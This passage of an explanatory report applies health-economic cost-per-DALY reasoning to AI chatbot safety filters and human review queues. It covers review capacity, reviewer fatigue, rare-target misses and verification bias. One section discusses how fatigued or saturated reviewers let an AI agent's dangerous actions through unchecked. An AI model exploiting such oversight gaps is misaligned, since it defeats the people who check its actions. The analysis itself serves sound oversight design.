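Claxton and colleagues compared local health spending with death rates across England and estimated that the health service gains one QALY for every extra £12,936 it spends. *The cost-per-QALY threshold in England* lists estimates of £5,000 to £18,317 by the same core group of researchers, all below NICE's range. If the true figure is about £13,000, a medicine that costs £30,000 per QALY displaces more than two QALYs for each one it provides. Vallejo-Torres and colleagues point out that the government offered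 no evidence that opportunity costs had risen. They attribute the threshold increase to pressure from the US government and drug companies.

Few poorer countries have data as detailed as England's, so researchers estimate those countries' thresholds indirectly. Woods and colleagues started from the English figure and scaled it down by income, using studies of how much people in richer and poorer countries will pay to reduce their risk of death. They estimated $3 to $116 for Malawi and $44 to $518 for Cambodia. The ranges are wide because nobody knows exactly how quickly the threshold falls with income. Ochalek and colleagues used data on how health spending affects illness and death in each country. The malaria study averages their results to get $115 per DALY in Uganda and $630 in Kenya.

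*Determining the efficiency path to universal health coverage* (Pichon-Riviere, Drummond and colleagues, 2023) uses only public statistics to estimate how much countries at a given income level have been spending for each extra year of life expectancy. It covers 174 countries. In Kenya, health spending is $83 a head. The typical country in Kenya's income group raises spending by 2.6% a year, which in Kenya would be about $2.16 a head, or $145 over a lifetime of 67 years. Life expectancy in that group rises by 0.28 years annually. Dividing $145 by 0.28, and adjusting for the share of life that Kenyans spend in good health, gives about $600 per QALY, close to the published $612. The published figure for Rwanda is $254, and the median is $163 in low-income countries and $18,218 in high-income ones.

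This method is easy to apply, but it doesn't show that the spending caused the longer lives, and its results depend on the government's spending plans. India's threshold is $487 if its health spending grows at the typical rate, and $2,534 if it raises that spending to 5% of GDP within five years. Still, the Kenyan estimates of $612 and $630 are somewhat reassuring because they are close despite coming from different methods.

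For years, many analysts used a simpler rule from the World Health Organization (WHO). An intervention was "very cost-effective" if it averted a DALY for less than a country's GDP per head, and "cost-effective" if for less than three times that amount. Chi, Blecher and colleagues (2020), in *What next after GDP-based cost-effectiveness thresholds?*, explain that the commission behind the figures wanted to show governments the value of spending on health rather than on other sectors. The rule has no direct link to what a health budget can buy.

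In Peru, the GDP-based rule classed the breast cancer drug trastuzumab as cost-effective, although it would have cost more than the country's whole budget for treating breast cancer. Bertram, Lauer and colleagues at WHO give this example in *Cost–effectiveness thresholds* (2016) and write that nobody should use the GDP figures alone to decide what to fund. Chi and colleagues suggest half of GDP per head as an interim guide, but warn that it will be too high or too low in many countries. Despite such criticism, *The Use of Cost-Effectiveness Thresholds for Evaluating Health Interventions* found GDP-based thresholds in 84.3% of studies of poorer countries from 2015 to 2020, up from 66% in an earlier review.

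### The price of each filter setting

Suppose the operator of the invented chatbot now sends every flagged message to a reviewer instead of blocking it automatically. Each review costs $0.50, reviewers never make mistakes, and each missed harm causes 0.02 DALYs, or the loss of about a week of healthy life. These figures are also invented, and the table shows daily totals.

| Setting | Reviews | Cost | DALYs averted | Extra cost per extra DALY averted |
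|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lax | about 200 | $100 | 2.0 | $50 |
| Middle | 1,158 | $579 | 3.2 | $399 |
| Strict | 5,180 | $2,590 | 3.8 | $3,350 |

Moving from the lax setting to the middle one adds 958 reviews and catches 60 more harms. Moving from there to the strict setting adds 4,022 reviews and catches only 30 more. The cost per DALY therefore rises eightfold with each move.

The strict setting's average cost hides how expensive its extra reviews are, for the same reason that overall precision can mislead. Across all its reviews, the setting costs $682 per DALY averted, which looks close to the estimates for Kenya, but the extra reviews cost $3,350 per DALY averted.

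The next table gives the daily net health benefit, in DALYs, at three of Pichon-Riviere and colleagues' thresholds. It uses the same $0.50 cost per review everywhere, although wages differ between countries.

| Setting | $254 (Rwanda) | $612 (Kenya) | $4,355 (median upper-middle-income country) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lax | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Middle | 0.9 | 2.3 | 3.1 |
| Strict | −6.4 | −0.4 | 3.2 |

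The lax setting is best at Rwanda's threshold, the middle setting at Kenya's, and the strict setting at the highest of the three. At Kenya's threshold, the strict setting is worse than having no filter, because clinics could have used the $2,590 to avert more than 4 DALYs. The strict setting would still have passed under the old GDP rule, because $3,350 is less than twice Kenya's GDP per head, which is $1,909 in these data.

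In Malawi, the range is $3 to $116, so even the lax setting may not be worth its $50 per DALY. Whether people in poor countries should get less protection as a result is an ethical question.

The calculation also depends on who pays for the reviews. An opportunity-cost threshold is right for a health ministry or a charity with a fixed health budget, because each review takes money from other care. A technology company would probably have spent the money on something other than health. Woods and colleagues explain that when costs fall outside the health budget, the relevant figure is how much people value health compared with other things they could buy. That figure may be much higher, so a company with money to spare can't use Kenya's $612 to justify a lax filter there.

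So far, a false positive has cost only $0.50 because a perfect reviewer releases the message, but the user still has to wait. Suppose each wrongly flagged user loses 0.0001 DALYs, which is less than an hour of healthy life. The strict setting flags 3,992 more harmless messages than the middle one, which cancels 0.4 of the 0.6 extra DALYs it would avert. The price of each extra DALY averted triples to about $10,000. If each user loses about 80 minutes, moving from middle to strict produces no net health gain. With the smaller loss, the price per DALY of moving from lax to middle rises only from $399 to about $430, so ignoring small losses to users mainly misleads an operator who is considering the strict setting.

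The estimate of harm matters just as much. If a missed harm causes a loss of 0.002 DALYs instead of 0.02, every price in the ladder is ten times as high. An operator who can't measure the harm precisely should calculate how large it would have to be to change which setting is best. At Kenya's threshold, the strict setting is best when the loss from a missed harm exceeds about 0.11 DALYs, or 40 days of healthy life.

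### What people will accept

Operators could also ask the people affected by errors what error rates they would accept. For *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI*, Arvidsson, Widén and colleagues (2026) posted a questionnaire to random samples of 500 doctors and 500 other adults in Sweden. It described three medical tasks, gave the accuracy of human staff, and asked how many cases an AI could be allowed to miss or refer unnecessarily. In one task, a nurse decides which patients with chest pain need emergency care, and refers 84 of 100 real emergencies. Doctors wanted the AI to catch 95, and the public wanted it to catch all 100. The nurse also refers 66 of 100 patients who don't need emergency care, and both groups wanted the AI to reduce that to 50.

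The response rates were 45% for doctors and 31% for the public, so the answers may not represent everyone. The question also let people ask for fewer errors of both kinds, but a real filter usually has to accept more of one to reduce the other. In the University of Gothenburg's *AI must outperform physicians*, Arvidsson says it is easy to build an AI that never misses a disease: "just make it say that everyone is sick!" The results also can't be applied directly to rare harms. A false positive rate of 50% may be tolerable for chest pain, but at that rate the invented chatbot would wrongly flag 49,900 messages a day.

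Other surveys also find that people hold AI to a higher standard than humans. In *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?*, 44 staff of a Danish radiology department accepted an average error rate of 11.3% from colleagues reading knee scans but only 6.8% from AI. The survey was an informal poll at a morning meeting and didn't separate missed disease from false alarms. If an operator rejects a filter for failing to meet this higher standard, even though it is better than the available human alternative, more harm remains in place.

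Choice experiments come closer to measuring a trade-off, because they make people give up one thing to get another. Hendrix asked 91 American primary care providers to choose 15 times between two imaginary AI systems for breast screening and a radiologist working alone. The systems differed in six ways, including the share of cancers missed and the share of healthy women with a false positive, both ranging from 6% to 15%. Providers were 36 percentage points more likely to recommend an AI whose miss rate was nine points lower than radiologists'.

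For the respondents as a whole, cutting missed cancers from 15% to 6% mattered about 1.6 times as much as the same cut in false positives. At a cancer prevalence of 0.6%, that implies a missed cancer is about 260 times as bad as a false positive, close to the lower end of the range from Hendrix's QALY model. The match may be a coincidence, since the respondents may have compared percentages without thinking about how rare cancer is. Other participants had also referred most of them, so they may have shared similar views.

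Respondents disagreed in ways the average doesn't show. In Hendrix's analysis, 45% of respondents fell into a group that cared at least twice as much about missed cancers as about anything else, and another 24% cared most that a radiologist checked every image. *Implementing artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Pearce, Carter and colleagues, 2025) reports an Australian experiment with 802 people eligible for breast screening, of whom 40% mainly wanted accuracy and 42% were strongly against AI. On average, respondents would let AI replace one of the two human readers if their results came 10 days sooner, and let it decide which images a specialist sees if they came 21 days sooner. Introducing AI against people's wishes could cut participation by up to 22%, which might lead to more deaths than a small gain in accuracy would prevent.

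These studies are more useful for checking a cost ratio than for setting one. They concern diagnosis, where either kind of error often harms the same patient. With a safety filter, one person may be denied an answer while a missed harm injures someone else, and a survey of users would reach only the first. Developers still set most performance targets for medical AI themselves, and *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI* notes that it is often unclear whether they consider users' preferences.

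### Harms that resist a price

DALYs count illness and death, so they miss much of what safety filters affect. A filter that blocks a lawful political argument restricts someone's speech without making them ill. Human review reduces wrongful blocks but exposes private messages to strangers. A fake nude image of a real person may cause depression, which DALYs include, but it would wrong that person even if they stayed healthy.

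The operator can still compare settings without converting these harms into DALYs. In the invented example, each extra harm caught costs $1 at the lax setting, $8 when moving from lax to middle, and $67 from middle to strict. If the filter looked for fake nude images instead of bad medical advice, its operator would still have to judge whether preventing one more is worth $67 and having staff read 133 more innocent people's messages.

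Even the value of health is disputed. *The social value of a QALY* reports model estimates from £10,000 to £70,000 per QALY, based on what the UK spends to prevent a road death. NICE values some QALYs more than others and will pay £100,000 to £300,000 per QALY for treatments for ultra-rare diseases. Such disputes matter only if they change the decision. In the example they don't, because all of these values are far above $3,350 and so favour the strict setting.

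In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) recommend setting limits on catastrophic misuse in advance instead of putting a value on the harm. They note that risk estimates for rare or new kinds of catastrophe tend to give a very broad range rather than a clear line. They therefore recommend wide safety margins and consulting people outside the company before setting the limits. Sixteen AI companies agreed at a 2024 summit in Seoul to define the point at which severe risks become intolerable. Raman and colleagues' list of risks includes biological weapons and cyberattacks, but also large-scale discrimination and sexual images of children, so it covers some of the rights that DALYs leave out.

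The usual reply is that every cut-off implies a price, just as it implies a cost ratio. If the chatbot's operator picks the middle setting over the other two, that choice is consistent with valuing a DALY at between $399 and $3,350, whether or not anyone calculated it. Bertram and colleagues give the example of an Australian committee that advises on public funding of medicines. It had no fixed threshold, but a later analysis of its decisions found an implied limit of about 46,400 Australian dollars per QALY.

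An implied price isn't necessarily what anyone believes a life is worth. The Australian committee also considered how much it trusted the clinical evidence, and a company may choose a cut-off because it has too few reviewers or because it was the software's default. The calculation is most useful for finding inconsistencies. If a company's filters imply that it will pay $67 to stop one dangerous answer about medicines but only $1 to stop an equally dangerous one about self-harm, it could prevent more harm for the same money by moving some from the first to the second.

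The reply works less well for catastrophes, because an operator who can only guess at their probability can't work out what value its cut-off places on avoiding one. A limit with a wide margin reflects that uncertainty better than a precise figure, but the operator should still count the blocked messages and hours of review that the limit requires. Otherwise nobody can tell when the same effort would prevent more harm elsewhere.

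## When there are more flags than reviewers can handle

The chatbot's operator has a fixed number of trained reviewers on any given day, so some flagged messages may go unread even if it can pay $0.50 to review each one. Review capacity is the number of flagged messages these reviewers can examine properly in a day. If the filter flags more than that, the operator has to decide which ones to leave unread.

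Suppose the chatbot's reviewers can read 600 messages a day, another invented figure. The operator has promised never to block a message without review, so if nobody gets to a flagged message that day, the chatbot answers it as usual. Suppose for now that reviewers never make mistakes.

| Setting | Flags a day | Share reviewed | Harms caught, random order | Harms caught, highest scores first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
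| Strict | 5,180 | 12% | 22 | 125 |
| Middle | 1,158 | 52% | 83 | 125 |
| Lax | about 200 | 100% | 100 | 100 |

If reviewers pick flagged messages at random, the strict setting protects users least. Reviewers read only 12% of its flags, so they catch only 12% of the 190 harmful messages among them. The lax setting flags far fewer harmful messages, but reviewers read them all. When there are more flags than reviews, the number of harmful messages caught by random review is the number of reviews multiplied by the filter's precision. An operator who lowers the cut-off after a bad incident without adding reviewers may therefore let more harm through.

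The operator could instead hold every flagged message until someone reads it. No flagged harmful message would get through, but at the strict setting about 4,400 harmless messages a day would go unanswered, which amounts to blocking them automatically.

Carrying unread flags over to the next day doesn't help either. The middle setting produces 558 more flags a day than the reviewers can clear, so after a week the backlog is about 3,900 messages, or six and a half days' work. If reviewers took the oldest messages first, someone asking about a child's fever would wait almost a week for an answer.

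*Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) models this problem for social media posts. The algorithm classifies each post, decides whether to send it for human review, and schedules the reviews, while the numbers of posts and available reviewers change over time. The classical theory of when an algorithm should defer to a person assumes that each deferral carries a fixed penalty and gets an immediate answer. In this model, the delay depends on what else the algorithm has sent to the queue, so the penalty for a flag includes the longer wait it causes for other flags.

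### Reading the highest scores first

Reviewers catch many more harms if they start with the highest scores. The first 200 or so messages they read are the ones that the lax setting would flag, and 100 of these are harmful. They then read 400 of the 958 messages that the middle setting flags but the lax one doesn't. Sixty of the 958 are harmful, so at that rate reviewers catch about 25 more harms (400 × 60 ÷ 958), for a total of 125. The true figure is probably a little higher, because the higher-scoring messages in that group are more likely to be harmful.

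The total is the same at the strict setting, because the reviewers never reach the messages that only the strict setting flags. With ranked review, the extra flags from a cut-off that is too low make no difference. This is true only if the scores put messages in a useful order. If a filter gives only a yes or a no, or its scores are nearly all close to 0 or 1, reviewers see the messages in close to random order.

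Hospital data show how much a good ranking helps when review time is short. In *A simulation-based evaluation of machine learning models for clinical decision support*, Mišić, Rajaram and Gabel (2021) used 19,331 surgical admissions at a Los Angeles hospital, 5% of which led to an emergency readmission within 30 days. They simulated a clinician who sees the eight patients with the highest predicted risk on each working day. A clinician working only on Mondays saw 258 of the patients who were later readmitted when using a model with laboratory results (AUROC 0.85), 66% more than the 155 seen when using a model without them (AUROC 0.73). The advantage was about 60% with two working days a week and 34% with five, because a clinician with more time can make up for a poor ranking by seeing more patients.

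Their results also show diminishing returns from extra reviews. With the better model, the clinician found about 0.30 future readmissions per patient seen in the Monday sessions. The rate fell to 0.20 for the extra patients seen by adding Wednesdays, and to 0.10 for those seen by adding the other three weekdays.

When the score is available also matters. Two older scoring rules ranked patients about as well as the model that used no laboratory results, but the clinician could use them only on the day a patient left hospital. With Monday sessions, the rules led the clinician to 86 and 91 of the readmitted patients, compared with 155 for the model. A safety filter that scores a conversation only after it has ended would have a similar disadvantage.

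### Deciding whether to hire

The operator can decide whether to hire by looking at how many harms one more review would catch. At 600 reviews a day, one more catches about 0.063 harms, and this holds until the reviewers have read all 1,158 of the middle setting's flags. After that, only the messages that the strict setting adds are left. Only 0.75% of these are harmful, so each further review catches about 0.0075 harms.

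Suppose one reviewer reads 200 messages a day for $100, so the operator now has three. A fourth and a fifth would each catch about 12.5 more harms a day, at $8 per harm. A sixth would catch about 10, because the middle setting's flags would run out before the end of the day. A seventh would catch only 1.5, at $67 per harm. At 0.02 DALYs per harm, the sixth reviewer costs about $490 per DALY averted and the seventh about $3,350. An operator spending from a health budget with Kenya's threshold of $612 should hire the sixth reviewer but not the seventh. If the reviewers have to be doctors, who are scarce in countries such as Rwanda, each review may cost much more and the operator should stop hiring sooner.

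A better filter can be an alternative to hiring more reviewers. In the simulation by Mišić and colleagues, a clinician working one day a week with the better model found almost as many future readmissions (258) as one working two days with the weaker model (263). A hospital could compare the price of the laboratory data with the clinician's wages for a second day. A chatbot operator could make the same comparison for a better filter, or for an automated second check that removes some false positives before reviewers see them.

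Reviews also differ in length. *Estimating the opportunity costs of bed-days* values a day in a scarce hospital bed by the net benefit the next patient would have gained from it. This method accounts for how long each patient stays. The same reasoning applies to reviewers' minutes. If a typical review takes two minutes, a conversation that takes 20 minutes to review displaces ten typical reviews, which would have caught about 0.63 harms. Reviewing it is worthwhile only if it has more than a 63% chance of being harmful, or if the harm would be unusually serious.

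Reviewers may not be the main bottleneck. *Quantifying the Impact of Capacity Constraints in Economic Evaluations* estimates how much three obstacles reduced the net monetary benefit (the monetary value of the health gained, minus the cost) of a precision-medicine programme. A shortage of laboratory staff reduced it by £808,746, while a lack of awareness among the people who commission services reduced it by £4.9 million. Similarly, at the chatbot's middle setting, 40 harmful messages a day never enter the queue, so extra reviewers won't catch them unless the operator also lowers the cut-off.

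### Realised net benefit

Net benefit, as defined for decision curves, assumes that someone acts on every flag. *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models* (Singh, Shah and Vickers, 2023) uses the term "realised net benefit" for the part that an organisation can achieve with its actual resources. The table applies this idea to the chatbot and gives the result per 100,000 messages, assuming that catching a harm is worth 100 times the cost of reviewing a harmless message.

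| Setting | Unlimited reviews | 600 reviews, random order | 600 reviews, highest scores first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 140 | 16 | 120 |
| Middle | 150 | 78 | 120 |
| Lax | 99 | 99 | 99 |

Of the three settings, the lax one looks worst with unlimited reviews but is best with 600 reviews in random order. An operator who chose a setting from an ordinary decision curve and then gave reviewers an unsorted queue would get about half the benefit the curve predicted.

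Singh and colleagues illustrate the method with a hypothetical model that recommends patients for intensive care. If the hospital has three free beds and cannot add more, the constraint is absolute, and correctly identifying a fourth patient has no benefit. The constraint is relative if the hospital can convert surgical beds for patients at very high risk. Converting beds recovers some of the lost benefit, but false positives carry a higher penalty because an unnecessary admission may now tie up a surgical bed. The best way to allocate beds therefore depends on the constraint as well as the model.

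The chatbot's operator could create a similar reserve by borrowing nurses from a telephone helpline. If a nurse's review costs five times as much as an ordinary one, the value of a caught harm falls to 20 times the cost of a needless review, and the break-even probability rises from about 1% to about 5%. It would then be worth having nurses review the messages left over from the middle setting, 6.3% of which are harmful, but not those that only the strict setting flags, since only 0.75% of them are harmful.

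Jung, Kashyap and colleagues (2020), in *A framework for making predictive models useful in practice*, did this kind of analysis for Stanford Hospital before it put a model to use. The model predicted which patients were likely to die within 12 months, so that doctors could offer them advance care planning, a conversation about the care they would want if they became too ill to decide. To judge which patients should have the conversation, an experienced palliative care nurse read 191 records and said whether each patient's death within a year would be a surprise. The researchers could match 178 of these patients to the model's data, and the model's ranking of them agreed well with the nurse's judgments (AUROC 0.86).

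Jung and colleagues then simulated 5,000 days on a ward with about nine admissions a day. They measured benefit by savings in later healthcare costs, though they acknowledged that the purpose of these conversations is to respect patients' wishes. When staff could hold only one conversation a day, the hospital got just under half of the best-case benefit. When they could hold five, it lost very little, because few days had more than four suitable patients.

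Time was also a constraint. More than half of hospital stays lasted three days or less, and some patients went home before staff could finish the conversation. If planning took two days on average, these early discharges alone cut the benefit to about 75% of the best case. If staff could also hold at most three conversations a day and one in ten patients declined, the benefit fell to about 66%.

The most effective remedy in the simulation was an outpatient clinic that gave staff a second chance to reach patients the ward had missed. If the clinic could reach half of them, the benefit rose from about 66% to 76%. At every starting capacity, the clinic did more good than one extra conversation a day on the ward. A chatbot operator could copy this by reviewing leftover flags the next day and sending a correction to anyone who had received dangerous advice. The correction would come too late for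 some users, but it would help those who hadn't yet acted on the advice.

The Stanford simulation probably understates the harm false positives do to a queue. It limited only the number of suitable patients staff could help each day, so unsuitable patients never took up a place. This may not matter much in a ward where the nurse judged 29% of patients suitable, but it would hide most of the problem in the chatbot's strict queue, where about 96% of flags are false.

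### Two cut-offs instead of one

An operator willing to block some messages automatically can reserve its reviewers for those with intermediate scores. Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, study a policy with two cut-offs. The system clears items that score below the lower one, acts on items that score above the upper one, and sends the rest to a person. This is Pauker and Kassirer's rule for testing patients, with an added limit on the number of tests (here, human reviews).

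The operator then chooses the cut-offs by optimisation, comparing every pair that sends no more items to review than the budget allows and picking the one with the best expected result. Repeating this for different budgets gives a curve of the best achievable result at each level of staffing. The definition of "best" matters, because Muric and Minton's basic formula counts only the harmful items that the system correctly identifies, and an operator could maximise that count by blocking everything. They note that users can replace the formula with a measure that also penalises false positives.

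The table compares ways to use the chatbot's 600 reviews. The last two columns count a wrongly blocked message as 1 and a missed harm as 100 or 10, and leave out reviewers' wages.

| Policy | Harms caught | Harmless messages blocked | Cost at 100 to 1 | Cost at 10 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review the top 600, block nothing else | 125 | 0 | 7,500 | 750 |
| Block the top 200, review the next 600 | 138 | 100 | 6,340 | 720 |
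| Block the top 558, review the next 600 | 160 | 436 | 4,440 | 840 |
| Block all 1,158 middle-setting flags, no reviewers | 160 | 998 | 5,000 | 1,400 |

At a ratio of 100 to 1, the promise never to block without review leads to large losses. Even having no reviewers and blocking everything the middle setting flags would be better. At 10 to 1, the promise adds very little loss. A blocked question is a small loss, but a wrongful account ban or call to the police is much worse, so the case for reviewing every flag is stronger when a flag could lead to one.

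Automatic blocking also changes which messages reviewers should read. Without it, they should start with the messages most likely to be harmful, because those would otherwise get through. When the filter blocks automatically, a reviewer who reads a message with a 95% chance of harm will nearly always confirm a block that would have happened anyway. Muric and Minton show that if both kinds of error are equally bad, a review is most valuable at a probability of 50%, where the automatic decision is least reliable. By the same reasoning, if one error is worse than the other, reviews are most valuable at the break-even probability, which is about 1% when missing a harmful message is 100 times as bad as blocking a harmless one.

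This also limits what a review can be worth. At the break-even probability, blocking the message without review has an expected loss slightly less than the cost of one wrongful block, so even a perfect review can't save more than that. If a wrongly blocked question costs a user the equivalent of 20 cents, a $0.50 review is never worthwhile for an operator that is free to block automatically. Human review makes sense only if wrongful blocks are fairly costly or the operator has other reasons to keep people involved, such as a legal duty.

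Muric and Minton tested their method on simulated scores and found diminishing returns from additional reviews throughout. With evenly balanced classes, reviewing 20% of items gave an F1 of about 0.93. They also applied the method to their company's record-matching system, where reviewing fewer than 3% of pairs gave an F1 above 0.985. Nobody had checked the pairs, so this second F1 is an estimate that treats the system's own scores as accurate probabilities. Overconfident scores would inflate it.

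Their calculations also assume that human reviewers are always right. Muric and Minton made this assumption to isolate the effects of the cut-offs and the budget, and left reviewers' errors to later work. An operator who sets cut-offs this way will send reviewers the hardest cases and count every answer as correct.

### People miss what they rarely see

A filter's precision is also the prevalence of harmful messages among those its reviewers see. At the chatbot's strict setting, about 4% of the messages in an unsorted queue are harmful, compared with about 50% at the lax setting. Psychologists have found that people miss more targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* summarises the original experiments by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, in which people searching images missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one and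 30% when only 1% did.

Trained professionals make the same kind of error. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of a hospital's screening service over nine months. Cancer remained rare, at about 1% of cases, and the radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a laboratory, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers. All six found 7 of the 15 cancers that the service had missed.

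The two conditions differed in more than prevalence. In the clinic, only one radiologist read each inserted case, and in the laboratory the radiologists knew they were in an experiment. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation is unlikely to explain the gap, because people should try harder when they think the patients are real. They couldn't test high prevalence in the clinic, because doctors would notice if half of their screening patients suddenly had cancer.

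In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one, but their ability to distinguish targets from other items showed no consistent change. Reviewers therefore seem mainly to raise their own cut-off, without anyone deciding that they should. The analysis found no reliable difference between professionals and novices. The average effect may be overestimated, because smaller studies tended to report bigger effects, a common sign of publication bias.

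It is less clear how far this applies to people who read messages. A radiologist searches an image for something that may be hidden, while a chatbot reviewer usually sees the whole message and has to classify it. Caruso and colleagues describe classification experiments with the opposite result. When one category became rare and participants received no feedback, they widened it to include items they would previously have left out. A reviewer who rarely sees a dangerous message might therefore start to treat mild ones as dangerous. An operator has to test its reviewers to find out which way they drift.

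Reviewers can also miss rare types of harm in a queue with high overall precision. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from Airport Scanner, a game in which players look for 78 kinds of illegal item in luggage. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The chatbot's reviewers might recognise common overdose questions and still miss a kind of poisoning they see once a year.

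Psychologists disagree about why people miss rare targets, and their explanations suggest different remedies. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that many misses were hasty responses that people corrected when given the chance, so an undo button would help. This explanation fits the radiologists less well, because they were filing standard clinical reports rather than pressing a key as fast as they could. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested 60 people with targets in 10% or 50% of searches and attributed most misses to wandering attention. If they are right, shorter shifts or more varied work might help more.

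Many remedies have failed in experiments. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several, including making people wait before they answer and showing them which parts of an image they haven't looked at. The paper proposes adding items with known targets and telling people afterwards whether they found them. In an experiment with 102 students, this made people better at finding the real targets, with no increase in false alarms. Later experiments suggested that it works by making targets seem more common, and that it helps much less with targets that don't resemble the planted ones. Airports already project images of fake weapons into X-rays of real bags, mainly to train and monitor staff.

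Planted messages would use some of the chatbot's review capacity. If 50 of the 600 daily reviews went to them, reviewers would read about three fewer harmful messages a day. If reviewers miss 20% of the harmful messages they read, planting messages is worthwhile when it lowers that share to below about 18%. Given the results for rare harms, the operator should choose planted messages from many categories of harm, including ones that reviewers almost never see.

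### Tired reviewers

People can also do fewer reviews properly when they have already done many. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations that use AI agents, calls this problem "oversight saturation". Repeated requests for approval wear people down until they approve by reflex. Reviewers may also come to trust the automated system too much, stop following the task, and eventually lose the skills they need to judge it. According to the framework, this can happen unnoticed long before a specific failure.

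Speeding up reviews under pressure can reduce the number of harmful messages caught. Suppose the chatbot's reviewers read 600 flagged messages a day, starting with the highest scores, and miss 10% of the harmful ones. They catch about 113 harmful messages. If they rushed through all 1,158 messages flagged at the middle setting instead, they would catch more only if their miss rate stayed below about 30%. A manager who tracks completed reviews would see productivity almost double whether or not the reviewers caught more harmful messages.

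Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated how reviewer fatigue could affect the oversight of AI agents. The test set had 125 actions that a programming agent might take, such as installing software or deleting files, and many were deliberately ambiguous. A filter that combined fixed rules with a language model scored each action for risk. Actions that scored above the cut-off went to a simulated reviewer, and the rest went ahead.

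The simulated reviewer made no mistakes up to a certain number of reviews. After that, each further review reduced the chance of catching a dangerous action by two percentage points, until that chance reached 20%. The table gives the share of dangerous actions that got through for three levels of capacity.

| Reviews before fatigue | Best share of actions to send for review | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if everything goes to review |
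|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In each case, sending every action to the reviewer was less safe than sending only some of them. But this follows from the fatigue curve, which Turan assumed rather than measured in people. The simulation shows that more oversight can reduce safety if reviewers tire in roughly this way. An operator can't use it to work out how many reviews a real person can handle.

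The best shares are also specific to this test. Turan had labelled 83 of the 125 actions, about two-thirds, as needing approval or blocking. Such actions are much rarer in ordinary work, so most escalations there would tire the reviewer without catching one, and the best share would probably be far lower than 64%.

Even at the best share with a capacity of 25, the reviewer received 80 actions, more than three times as many as they could review without fatigue. A tired reviewer in this model still catches at least a fifth of dangerous actions, while an action that skips review always goes ahead. Extra escalations do harm only when they tire the reviewer before a dangerous action comes up for review. If the reviewer could read the riskiest actions first, adding safer ones at the end of the queue would do no harm in the model. The chatbot's operator can sort its queue to some extent, but a person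 supervising an agent often has to answer each request as it arrives, and so has more reason to limit the number of requests.

### When reviewers disagree

Treating a reviewer's answer as correct also assumes that a correct answer exists. Turan had three reviewers label the same 125 actions and measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.52, which is usually described as moderate. One reviewer considered 87 of the actions safe, and another only 45.

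These reviewers were AI personas that Turan set up to be cautious, pragmatic or strict about compliance. Some disagreement was therefore built in, so the figure doesn't estimate how much human reviewers would disagree. But if human reviewers differ in similar ways, operators that use review decisions to measure their filter could mistake a change of shift from a cautious reviewer to a pragmatic one for a change in the filter's precision. Written guidelines with worked examples can reduce this kind of disagreement, but people may still differ about how much risk is acceptable.

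Having two people read each message guards against individual errors but halves the number of messages they can cover. If two of the chatbot's reviewers each read the 300 highest-scoring messages, they would see about 106 harmful messages instead of 125. Suppose the operator blocks a message if either reviewer considers it harmful, and the two make independent errors. Double review then catches more harm only if each reviewer misses more than about 18% of the harmful messages they read.

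Two reviewers who read the same queue are unlikely to make independent errors, because harm is equally rare for both. Becker and colleagues report that double reading reduced misses of rare targets in some experiments but not in others. An operator with few reviewers might do better to reserve second readings for messages that the first reviewer finds difficult and for categories where a single miss would be most serious.

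## Measuring the harms that a filter misses

The calculations so far depend on knowing how many harmful messages get past the filter, which is hard to measure. Reviewers read what the filter flags, so they can count its false positives, but the missed harms are among the messages that nobody reads. Without an estimate of the missed harms, the operator doesn't know the filter's sensitivity and can't work out the best cut-off.

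### Verification bias

Researchers who evaluate diagnostic tests have the same problem. They need a definitive check, such as a biopsy, to find out whether a test was right, but doctors rarely order one for a patient whose test was normal. If the researchers count only patients who had the check, they leave out most of the missed cases, and the test looks more sensitive than it is. This error is called verification bias, and Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published a widely used correction for it in 1983.

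Cronin and Vickers (2008) give a hypothetical example in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*. In it, 500 people have a scan. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy and 50 of those have cancer. Of the 400 with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy and 5 of those have cancer. Among people with biopsies, the scan found 50 of 55 cancers, an apparent sensitivity of 91%. The correction for missing biopsies assumes that, among people with the same scan result, cancer is as common in those without biopsies as in those with them. That gives about 67 cancers among the abnormal scans and 50 among the normal ones, so the corrected sensitivity is 57%.

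Many researchers have overlooked this bias. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found it in 54% of 112 studies from major medical journals.

The correction works only if doctors chose whom to biopsy based on the scan result alone. If the 40 people with normal scans had biopsies because of worrying symptoms, they were probably sicker than the other 360, and the correction overstates the number of missed cancers. The corrected sensitivity is also unstable when few missed cases turn up. With one cancer among those 40 biopsies instead of five, it would be 87%, and with none it would be 100%. In a simulated screening study of 5,000 people, 10% of whom had the definitive check, Cronin and Vickers got estimates about as imprecise as those from a study of 100 people who all had the check.

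### How many clean reviews it takes

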